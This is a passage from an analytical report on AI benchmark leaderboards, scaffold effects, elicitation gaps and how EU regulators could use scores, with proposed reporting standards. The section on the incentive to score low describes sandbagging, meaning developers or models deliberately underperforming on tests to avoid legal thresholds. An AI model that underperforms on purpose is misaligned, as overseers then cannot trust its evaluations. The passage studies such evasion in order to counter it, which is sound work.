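The regulator would also have to choose the reasoning effort, because the scores in the table average three settings. Averaged over scaffolds, GPT-6.1 Sol again falls on both sides of the line, scoring 59.4% at low effort and 63% at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon passes at low effort with 60.4% but fails at high effort with 56.3%, so a rule that required the highest setting would miss it.

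Regulators could base the trigger on a model's score with a locked scaffold or on its best-system score. The Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which suggests using a locked scaffold and equal conditions. But the duties are meant to prevent harm, and a malicious user won't stay with the regulator's scaffold, so the best-system score is the better measure for that purpose.

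The best-system score is also the safer choice because wrongly excluding a model can do more harm than wrongly including one. The developer of a wrongly included model pays for unnecessary evaluations and paperwork, which is a serious burden for a small company, but the evaluations would reveal the mistake. If the regulator wrongly excludes a model, nobody may look at it again until something goes wrong.

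On ShellBench, taking each model's best result from the five scaffolds would also make the outcome less sensitive to the exact threshold. Four models score at least 63.7% in their best scaffold, and the next, Muse Wonder Full, scores 56%, so any threshold from 57% to 63% would select the same four. Luck can inflate the highest of five results, but if a model's scaffolds were equally good, it would typically add only a little over one point.

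Even a best-system score covers only the scaffolds that somebody has tried. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reach 60% in five ready-made scaffolds, so it is unlikely to do so in a sixth, but those failures are weaker evidence about how it would score in a scaffold that a skilled team built around it. An open leaderboard would include some of these custom scaffolds. It would also include scores that depend on narrow tuning or copied answers, so a regulator would have to check the logs of any entry that triggered a duty.

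### A worked proposal for Europe

The Commission has a detailed proposal for a benchmark test but has not adopted it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They suggest six public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, and demonstrate the method on 33 models using four of these benchmarks.

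The method combines the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across the models. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat that sum as a measure of general capability. They multiply each score, written as a fraction from 0 to 1, by a weight. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight, 3.27, followed by MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, at 2.60; MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, at 2.30; and HumanEval, which asks for short programs, at 1.98. They then add the four results and subtract 5.25 to get the model's overall score.

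A regulator would pick a reference model at the border of the class and use its score as the threshold. In the demonstration, the reference is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, and eight other models score higher.

A developer would run the cheapest test first and stop if its model did badly. Under the proposal's illustrative figures, a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would not count as having high-impact capabilities, and the developer would not have to run the other tests.

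In the demonstration, poor elicitation left DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, in 31st place out of 33, far below DeepSeek-V3 in fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens before it submitted an answer. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so the first step would have exempted one of the strongest open-weight models of its time from further testing.

Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the elicitation was broken and that a real version would need much more care. They also tested whether small errors would change the ranking. When they added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores, about 98% of pairs of models kept their order. This suggests that ordinary measurement error has little effect on the ranking, but the test doesn't cover the effect of an overly tight token limit, which lowers all of a model's scores together.

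For agent benchmarks, the proposal would require a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that the scaffold doesn't have to be the best possible one, because the test only has to compare models. This argument works if the scaffold lowers every model's score by about the same amount. On ShellBench, Claude Code lowers GPT-6.1 Sol's score by about eight points and raises Claude Sonnet 5.5's by four, so a simple scaffold should at least be tested with many models before it becomes a legal requirement.

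The proposal calls for updates every six months, which may be too slow. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score, though the regulator could set a lower maximum to allow for faulty tasks. Without that adjustment, SWE-bench Verified would still count as usable with a top score of 97%, long after OpenAI stopped recommending it.

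### Watching trends

Governments also want to know how fast AI is improving and how far open-weight and foreign models trail the leaders. Leaderboards suit this purpose better than legal thresholds, because no single model's score has to be exactly right. If a locked scaffold takes five points off every model's score, the measured rate of progress is still correct.

Leaderboard scores misstate progress when the scaffold's effect changes from one model generation to the next. On the corrected version of Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's models improved from 54.8% with GPT-5.4 to 87.3% with GPT-6 Astra in the Terminus 2 scaffold, a rise of 32.5 points. In Codex, the same two models scored 77.3% and 87.4%, a rise of 10.1 points. Progress looks three times as fast in Terminus 2, mostly because GPT-5.4 scored unusually low there.

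Rerunning old models whenever the scaffold changes, or tracking two or three scaffolds at once, would reveal some of these problems. A government that wants to know the highest capability people can reach also needs a record of the best scores achieved by any system, since scores from a fixed scaffold can stay below that level for years.

Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Four of the ShellBench scaffolds ran all twelve models. In those four, the best American model led the best Chinese one by these margins:

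- 30.6 points in Codex
- 24.1 points in Pi
- 23.4 points in OpenClaw
- 19.2 points in Claude Code

The American lead is large in every scaffold, so a policymaker could rely on its direction. But its size varies by more than half, which matters for converting the gap into months or judging whether export controls on chips are working. Although two of the four American companies whose models were in the study also make Codex and Claude Code, that doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way, since both DeepSeek models did best in Claude Code.

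Third-party leaderboards cover foreign models well. Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main labs but also seeks out the best open-weight models and the best models from outside the United States. Testers can run open-weight models without the developer's permission. These models also deserve more elicitation than most, because once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

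### Checking what developers claim

To check a company's published score, a regulator needs a score from the same system the company tested, with the same scaffold, budget and tasks. Leaderboards rarely use that exact setup, so a lower leaderboard score is weak evidence that the company was dishonest.

Even on exam questions, a gap between a third party's score and the developer's can be a false alarm. Anthropic reported about 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of three points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but couldn't find the exact cause, because testers often don't publish their prompts or temperatures. Its later comparison of eight leading models found almost no difference from the developers' figures. A regulator who sees a ten-point gap on this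 benchmark therefore has good reason to ask for the settings, but not to accuse the company.

Developers' safety claims are often that a model cannot do something. Leaderboards are more useful for checking these claims than claims that a model can do something, since one valid high score is enough to disprove them. A low score doesn't confirm them, because the model may do much better in a different scaffold, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on CORE-Bench.

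For a regulator testing whether a developer has exaggerated what its model can do, the best leaderboard is one with a locked scaffold close to the developer's own. An open leaderboard is better for testing whether the developer has understated it, because many teams are trying to get more out of the same model.

Developers' reports give regulators some idea of how hard they tried to elicit their models' capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' disclosures with the Code's requirement. The disclosed methods include flexible token limits in tests of cyberattack skills and pass@5 results in some tests related to weapons. Five attempts may be realistic for a patient attacker. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rises from 62.5% to 75.1% when it gets three attempts and only one has to succeed.

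### Who answers for an ability that a scaffold adds?

Suppose a company honestly tests and releases a model that can't reliably break into a protected network. Six months later, a startup builds a scaffold that, without any further training, lets the same model do so reliably.

European law is clearer about retraining than about scaffolds. In the Code's transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) recognizes that someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model may take on a provider's duties. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A scaffold normally doesn't change the network or use any training computation, so by that measure the startup does not become the provider of a new model. It may have other duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on what it sells.

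The original developer is therefore mostly responsible for foreseeing the new ability. Under the European Commission's Code, the developer must consider the products it plans to put the model into and any scaffolds and tools it knows people already use with similar models. After release, it must keep watching for new risks and give outsiders a way to report serious incidents.

That seems a reasonable division for ordinary scaffolds. A developer that tested only a bare command line when capable commercial scaffolds were already on sale should not be able to claim it was surprised by what they could do. It is harder to blame a developer for an unusual design that nobody had thought of. Someone who builds a scaffold for breaking into networks knows much more about the danger than the model's developer and should be held responsible for it. However, the provisions on general-purpose models barely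 cover such builders.

Open leaderboards can help regulators by making new abilities public. When Poetiq's refinement loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, anyone could see that people could get more from the model than its score without the loop suggested. A regulator should take the higher score into account if likely misusers could obtain or copy such a loop and afford to run it, but should not attribute the whole score to Google's work.

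### What never appears on a leaderboard

Leaderboards can only cover models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run, so it has no data on models that companies deploy only internally. A developer might use such a model for months to write software or to help train its successor.

The EU's AI Act may cover unreleased models, which third-party leaderboards can't test. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they never released it. To find out what such a model can do, a regulator would have to ask the developer or demand access.

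Public leaderboards also miss many of the abilities that worry regulators most. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's rules. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The language model may have misclassified some questions, but a complete absence is hard to explain that way. Newer agent benchmarks come closer to testing whether a model can develop AI on its own.

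Some gaps will remain, because publishing good test questions about making biological weapons would be dangerous. Leaderboards also usually test the public version of a model, whose safeguards may make it refuse. The grader would count a refusal as a failure, even if a user could get the answer by bypassing the safeguards.

General scores can still help a regulator decide which models to test for dangerous abilities. A model that repairs software well is a sensible candidate for cyberattack testing. The link is weaker in other fields, and Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding benchmarks would not be effective for assessing abilities in biology. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes using capability scores as a trigger together with separate safety benchmarks, many of which are still in development.

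### The incentive to score low

Companies normally want high scores, so most leaderboard safeguards are designed to prevent exaggeration. A legal threshold gives companies just below the frontier a reason to understate their models' capability instead. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, includes research showing that developers can make models underperform on chosen tests, which is known as *sandbagging*. The reviewers deliberately selected papers that criticize benchmarks, so their review shows that sandbagging is possible but not how common it is.

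A developer whose model scores just above the threshold could get below it with little effort. In the demonstration by Hobbhahn and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11, just above GPT-4o's 0.99. By their formula, about eight more wrong answers on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would have put it below the threshold. That four-point drop on one benchmark would be hard to notice, and the developer could cause it by choosing a slightly worse prompt, without retraining anything.

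The Code's test for a "similarly safe" model has the same weakness. If Gemini 4 Carbon were the reference model, GPT-6.1 Sol the new one and ShellBench the only relevant benchmark, a developer that could choose the scaffold could make Sol look no more capable than Carbon by picking Claude Code or Codex. Sol scores 0.9 points lower than Carbon in Claude Code and 0.1 points lower in Codex, but 3 to 8 points higher in three other scaffolds.

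The Code makes it harder to understate a model's capability. It requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, keep a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors, and guard against models that notice a test and deliberately do badly. But the developer runs the tests, and an outsider who sees only the final score can't tell whether a weak setup was careless or deliberate.

Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation. Companies also use the benchmarks that would trigger the duties to advertise, so a poor score could lose them customers. This advantage of public leaderboards is probably strongest for coding and reasoning tests, and much weaker for a test of knowledge about dangerous viruses, because no customer is looking for a high score there.

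They also propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer reported using, the regulator's result should count. That rule would discourage false reporting, but it wouldn't catch a developer that openly used a poor method unless the regulator were also free to try better ones.

### Leaderboards and direct testing

Leaderboards have advantages for a regulator with little money or staff. Outsiders usually run them, new models often appear within days, and the same test covers companies that would never cooperate. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if one run costs more than about $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Direct testing takes far longer, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

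The EU doesn't have enough staff to test everything that way. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 30 models each needed 20 days of testing for each of the four main risks in the Code, the work would take 2,400 team-days, or about a year for 11 teams. Each team would have roughly three people, and nobody would be left for other work.

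Independence is also a matter of degree. OpenClaw maintainers co-wrote ShellBench, Amazon's cloud business paid for the computing in its analysis, and a Google team helped verify early results. These ties don't make the scores wrong, but the Code requires its outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer whose model they test, and a regulator would have to check whether a leaderboard's operator meets that standard.

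Government institutes can do what a leaderboard can't, because developers may give them more than the public gets. The Code's list of what evaluators should receive is a good guide to what a serious test requires:

- a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained only to be helpful
- its private reasoning and other internal data, where the test calls for them
- earlier test results and relevant information about the training data
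- enough computing power for long runs and for repeating them
- engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the score artificially

Elicitation is a series of experiments. Testers first decide whose abilities they want to match, since a lone amateur and a well-funded criminal group would get different results from the same model. They run the model with suitable tools, read the logs to see why it failed, then change the prompt, the scaffold or the budget and try again. They may also fine-tune the model, as a determined attacker could with an open-weight one.

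This tuning can also make a model look better than it is, so the International Network's advice to keep separate tasks for the final measurement applies here. Testers have to check the logs for copied answers, because a model that finds the solution to a hacking exercise online has not shown that it can carry out the attack.

Direct testing has weaknesses too. Institutes have limited time, so they may also stop before they find the best a model can do. They often use secret tasks and unreleased models, which makes their work hard for outsiders to repeat. In countries where testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse to take part. A much higher leaderboard score published later can be the first sign that an institute missed something.

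Leaderboards work best as a way to choose which models a regulator tests directly. The regulator could use several leaderboards, set a low score threshold, and count each model's best valid score. A high score would lead to a test rather than the full set of legal duties, which would limit the harm from a lucky or overtuned result. The regulator would also have to test some low scorers at random, because otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by staying just below the threshold.

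## What reporting would separate the model from the elicitation?

Regulators choosing models to test and companies choosing a coding assistant both need to know how much of each score comes from the model and how much from the elicitation. Researchers have proposed four kinds of report that would help: a score in a locked scaffold, a best-system score with its budget, the elicitation gap between the two, and a grid of scores for several models in several scaffolds. Only the grid can separate a scaffold's general quality from its fit with a particular model, but it also costs the most. All four require a record of how the tests were run.

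### A locked score, a best score and the gap

A locked scaffold ranks models fairly within that scaffold, but the ranking may not hold in another. A best-system score gives a lower limit on what people can get from the model, since somebody has already reached it. That score means little without the budget, because a user who would pay 81 cents per puzzle can't get a score that cost $31 per puzzle.

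Publishing both scores for every model also explains why rankings disagree. For any two models,

lead in best-system scores = lead in the locked scaffold + difference in elicitation gaps

On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 6.2 points when both run in Terminus-2. GPT-5.4's best score is 8.6 points higher than its Terminus-2 score, an elicitation gap that Claude doesn't have, so GPT-5.4 leads by 2.4 points when the models' best scores are compared.

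The best system may have scored higher because of a better scaffold, a larger budget, more reasoning effort, tuning on the test tasks or luck, and the gap doesn't show which. The gap also depends on how many teams have worked on the model. An unpopular model may have a small gap only because nobody has tried to improve its score, so a leaderboard should state how many entries the best score was chosen from.

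Developers can fairly object that a locked scaffold penalizes a model trained to use different tools. GPT-5.4 nano scored 14.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Codex than in Terminus-2. Building the locked scaffold around several developers' conventions would partly address this. Epoch AI gives every model both a file editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style, partly because other developers often adopt these conventions. It also publishes results from Claude Code and Codex. A leaderboard can show the locked and native scores side by side, without treating either as the true one, so that readers can see how much a model loses outside its native scaffold.

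A locked scaffold that suited the models of 2024 may hold back those of 2026, but replacing it breaks the comparison with older results. Epoch AI handles this with version numbers and a dated list of changes, where it states whether it expects each change to affect scores. Its default graph shows only results from the upgraded scaffold of February 2026 onward. SWE-bench prints the release number of mini-SWE-agent beside each result.

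Version numbers show readers which results they shouldn't compare across an upgrade, but not how much the upgrade changed the scores. To measure that, the host has to run several models with both versions and publish both sets of scores. If every model gains about the same amount, readers can adjust the old scores. If the gains differ, the host has to rerun any model it wants to keep in the comparison. Epoch already reran key models after its upgrade, so it would mainly need to publish their old scores next to the new ones.

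### Grids and cheaper designs

Zhang and colleagues accept locked scaffolds and grids as the two valid ways to compare models on long tasks. Their smallest acceptable grid has two models and two scaffolds. The tester must use the same tasks, task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The scaffolds must also differ in something likely to matter, such as how they shorten a long history or report a tool's errors.

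In a two-by-two grid, the interaction shows up as the difference between the two models' gains, which was 8 points in the earlier ShellBench example. Measuring such a difference is harder than measuring one score, because it combines four scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and each score has a standard error of s, the difference has a standard error of

√(s² + s² + s² + s²) = 2s

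With s at 1.5 points, a difference of less than about six points could easily be luck. A small grid can therefore detect a seriously bad match between a model and a scaffold, but not a slightly bad one.

Besides their two variance measures and the ratio between them, Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the number of times a pair of models changes order and a measure called partial eta-squared:

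η²ₚ = SS interaction / (SS interaction + SS error)

Here SS error is the sum of squares from repeated runs of the same system. They warn that this measure tends to be too high in small grids, and that a high value doesn't necessarily mean any ranking changes.

Partial eta-squared can also make a small interaction look large. In their own experiment it is 0.92, calculated from the published runs, although the interaction accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The value is high because the measure compares the interaction only with the noise, and two runs of the same system never differed by more than one point. A table with every score and its error would be more useful, because readers could then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

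The usual objection to grids is their cost. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 testing three models in three scaffolds, with two runs of 100 tasks for each pair. That is 12 cents per attempt, so a two-by-two grid with the same runs and tasks per pair would cost about $96. However, their agents worked under tight limits. Runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged about $1.84 each, and at that price the two-by-two grid would cost about $1,500. A company or leaderboard host could afford that, but not every student could.

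A host can also fill in only part of a grid. Ten models and five scaffolds make 50 pairs. Suppose one scaffold is neutral and every model has a native scaffold among the other four. Running each model in the neutral scaffold and in its native one takes only 20 pairs and shows how much each model gains from its native scaffold. But if no Claude model runs in Codex and no GPT model runs in Claude Code, the results can't show whether Codex is a good scaffold in general or just suits OpenAI's models. Testing one leading Claude model in Codex and one leading GPT model in Claude Code would complete a two-by-two grid and bring the total to 22 pairs.

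Gorinova and colleagues ask for even less. Each submitter would change one thing other than the model and compare the result with a fixed baseline. For most coding agents, the simplest baseline is the same model run in mini-SWE-agent. They answer the objection that such tests are too expensive by arguing that choosing systems on misleading scores costs more. That is a good answer for a company buying software for thousands of programmers, but it is less convincing for a small team that pays for the test and gains little from it. It would be fairer for the host to pay for the baseline run.

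Staff time is often a larger obstacle than computing. Before Kapoor and colleagues built the software for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week. Their software connects a scaffold through one short Python function and spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts running time from weeks to hours. It also records every model call and its cost, so testers don't have to do this by hand.

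### What submitters would disclose

A grid is hard to interpret unless readers know how its scaffolds differ. Zhang and colleagues propose that every submission include a "Harness Card" with seven groups of fields. The right-hand column shows how they describe the most elaborate scaffold in their experiment.

| Group | What the submitter states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs; file and network access; time and step limits; script that starts the evaluation | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
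| Tools | Tools and how the scaffold describes and selects them; format of errors; errors that trigger a retry | Only tools relevant to the task; short descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit; order of the material; summaries; retrieval of earlier steps; lasting memory; caching | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; five relevant steps retrieved |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop; stopping rule; retries; delegation; returns to an earlier state | Three tries with growing delays; can go back three checkpoints |
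| Observability | Logs and checkpoints; whether others can audit failures | Full logs; last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | How the scaffold reads and checks output; self-checks; tests; final check of the patch | Self-checks; full output checks; detection of loops |
| Governance | Permissions; side effects; handling of secrets; points where a person approves an action | List of permitted tools |

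The experiment's logs show that the gains came from the context, tool and verification settings, which nobody could have told from the scores alone. In the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of important information as the history grew. Shorter histories and clearer error messages reduced both problems. The most elaborate scaffold also caught test commands that hadn't run any tests, and patches that broke other code.

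The permissions field for human approval is important for interpreting a coding score. If a person could reject the agent's bad ideas during the test, the score partly reflects that person's work.

The card covers the scaffold well but omits much of the rest of the setup. It has no field for reasoning effort, cost, the number of attempts, the number of versions a team tried or the maximum length of a response. Zhang and colleagues' limit on response length probably lowered their scores, but they disclose it in a separate table, so someone who saw only the card would have missed it. The card is also too short for anyone to rebuild the scaffold from it. Zhang and colleagues needed a 25-row table to specify their three scaffolds fully.

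Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require four items with every submission: the model, the scaffold's version, the task set's version and an environment hash. The hash is a short code calculated from the environment's files, so two testers who get the same hash almost certainly used the same environment. Software can produce all four items automatically, and they cover changes that a description of the scaffold would miss. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Claude Code after repairs to Terminal-Bench's tasks, and readers need the task set's version to know that the gain didn't come from a better agent. The list leaves out reasoning effort, even though Gorinova and colleagues point out that it can change results while the model's name and the agent's code stay the same.

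Government guidance deals more with how testers arrive at their final settings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft's practices are voluntary, apply to both language models and agents, and cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

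The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its July 2026 guidance. It advises testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts and the settings, and to keep full logs. They should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. This would let readers see whether a high score came from one planned test or was the best of 50 experiments. The network formally excludes agents from the guidance but says many of the practices apply to them too.

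Following the International Network's advice on tuning would make scores on small benchmarks less precise. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. On SWE-bench Verified, that would leave 100 to 150 of the 500 tasks for the final score. A score of 70% on 125 tasks has a standard error of 4.1 points from the choice of tasks alone, compared with 2.0 points on all 500. Teams could avoid this by tuning on tasks from the original SWE-bench that aren't in the Verified subset. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks matters more.

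A report should also make clear what kind of claim its score can support. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose a "validity card" for each benchmark that marks each check as pass, fail or not probed. A score counts as evidence about the model only if the grader can tell good work from bad, the model makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to test, and others can replay the run. τ-bench has a sound grader, but its scores vary with the scaffold, so they support claims about whole systems and not about models. A label like this would be easy to put at the top of a leaderboard, where more people would read it than in a technical appendix.

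### A minimal record

These proposals overlap, but none covers everything a reader needs to interpret a coding score. Eleven fields would cover most of it. The record would also give the score, the benchmark version and who ran the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, adds that evaluators should disclose any relationship with the developer.

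The table below fills in the record for two SWE-bench Verified results, both with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 65% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.8% in EPAM's epam-ai-run, the best result in the leaderboard data described earlier, so the elicitation gap is 11.8 points. The entries come from SWE-bench's description of its setup and from Martinez and Franch's analysis of the leaderboard. "Blank" marks information missing from both sources.

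| Field | 65% in mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% in epam-ai-run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Scaffold version | Release number on the leaderboard | Dated entry |
| Tools | Command line only | Blank |
| Reasoning effort | Blank | Blank |
| Token and money budget | Same public configuration for every model | Blank |
| Attempts per task | One | One graded patch; number of drafts unknown |
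| Variants tried | Blank | Blank |
| Tasks used for tuning | No tuning for higher scores | Blank |
| Network access | Blank | Blank |
| Run-to-run error | Blank | Blank |
| Released traces and code | Public code and instructions for a rerun | Closed code |

Four fields are blank for the locked score and seven for the best score, but some of these gaps matter more than others. If single runs vary here as much as in Badertdinov and colleagues' tests of other models, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.5 points, and picking the best of the ten Claude 4 Sonnet entries could add up to about three more points by chance. Chance therefore probably explains only a small part of the 11.8-point difference.

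Readers can't divide up the rest of the gain without the other missing details. If EPAM's agent spent ten times as much on each task, a buyer should compare 76.8% with what mini-SWE-agent could do on the same budget. If EPAM tuned its scaffold on the same 500 tasks, less of the gain would carry over to a customer's software. If its agent could reach the internet, somebody would have to check the logs for copied fixes. There is no evidence that EPAM did any of this, but a reader can't rule it out from the published information.

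A leaderboard should publish both the run-to-run error and a confidence interval of the kind ISED recommends, which can go by similar names. The run-to-run error measures how much the score varies when the model repeats the same tasks. The confidence interval estimates how far the score might move on a different set of similar tasks. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%.

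The average can also hide how reliable an agent is. On the repaired version of ComtradeBench, the trade-record collection benchmark, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.924. But in the worst fifth of their runs, GPT-5 averaged 0.720 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.799. A business that can't tolerate bad failures might reasonably prefer Claude Haiku 4.5 despite its slightly lower overall average.

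### Trade secrets and leaked answers

EPAM could report most of the missing details without publishing its code. The budget, reasoning effort, number of variants and rule on network access reveal little about how a scaffold works. Companies have a fair reason to protect prompts, detailed tool descriptions and full traces, which reveal much more.

ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developers of the tested system. The levels are meant mainly for dangerous information, but they would also suit trade secrets. The public could see the minimal record, while the leaderboard's host inspected the code and a sample of traces in confidence. Readers would then have to trust the host rather than the submitter, as they often must now.

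Demanding complete openness can lead companies to disclose less. Now that SWE-bench's Verified leaderboard no longer takes commercial entries, companies mostly announce their record scores themselves, and no host can require them to disclose anything. A reporting standard is therefore better if it is short enough for companies to accept.

Publishing traces creates another problem, because a successful trace contains the answer to the task and later models may train on it. ISED recommends keeping part of a benchmark's data private for this reason. A host could publish the traces for the public tasks and let only trusted reviewers read the rest.

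Someone also has to read the published traces, since a report of no cheating is weak evidence if nobody looked for it. CAISI encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed the logs when they report results for agents.

### Who could require each item

Leaderboard hosts can enforce reporting most directly, because they can reject incomplete entries. They could require every entrant to report the model and scaffold versions, tools, reasoning effort, budget, number of attempts and network access. Software can record most of these during the run. Hosts could also run each model in a locked scaffold themselves, which would let them measure the elicitation gap without relying on the entrant's choice of baseline.

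Conferences are better placed to require repeated runs and a clear separation between tuning and test tasks, because reviewers already judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues want reviewers to ask which scaffold a paper used as routinely as they ask about other experimental settings. If a paper claims that one model is better than another in general, reviewers could ask for at least a two-by-two grid. A paper that introduces a scaffold and makes no claim about models wouldn't need one.

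CAISI says better evaluation reports should inform procurement, among other decisions. A government office buying an AI product could include the tools, budget, network access and price in the tender, then require a test on its own tasks with the same settings. A best-system score is less useful to the office if the setup that earned it isn't the one for sale.

The number of variants tried and the tasks used for tuning are the hardest items to check, because only the team that built the system knows them. A leaderboard host can count submissions but can't see tests the team runs privately. Regulators with powers like those of the European Commission could ask for internal records and inspect traces and code that a company won't publish. Others can check indirectly by running the system on new tasks, where a heavily tuned scaffold should lose some of its advantage.

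### Do submitters comply?

Voluntary reporting is poor, although the most striking figures probably exaggerate the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one piece of basic information needed to repeat the test. The limit on output tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits were always empty.

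An empty field in this database doesn't prove that the developer withheld the information. Reuel and colleagues collected many results from leaderboards and through automatic converters, which could miss a setting reported in a paper's appendix. Temperature is also a doubtful test of good reporting, since SWE-bench no longer sets it in its mini-SWE-agent runs. And nobody could have filled in the fields for agents correctly before their format existed.

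The comparison between developers and outside testers is more informative because it covers the same models and benchmarks. Both groups had reported results for the same 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers filled in none. Some of this difference may also come from the converters, if outside testers more often use software whose output the database can read. But developers know their own settings best, so they should find it easiest to complete their reports.

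The SWE-bench Verified entries that don't name their model are a reminder that even the most basic field can go missing.

Poor records would do less harm if several organizations tested each model, because readers could at least compare their results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organizations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than 5%. Without the settings used in each test, readers can't tell whether such a difference comes from the scaffold, the budget or a mistake.

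Better reporting is clearly possible, since Epoch AI already publishes its prompt, tools, token limits and network rule for SWE-bench Verified. It also checked how much the tasks it leaves out matter, and found that excluding them would change GPT-5 mini's score in mini-SWE-agent from 59.9% to 59.8%. Epoch chose to do this, but Reuel and colleagues' figures suggest that few others will unless a host, a buyer or a regulator requires it.
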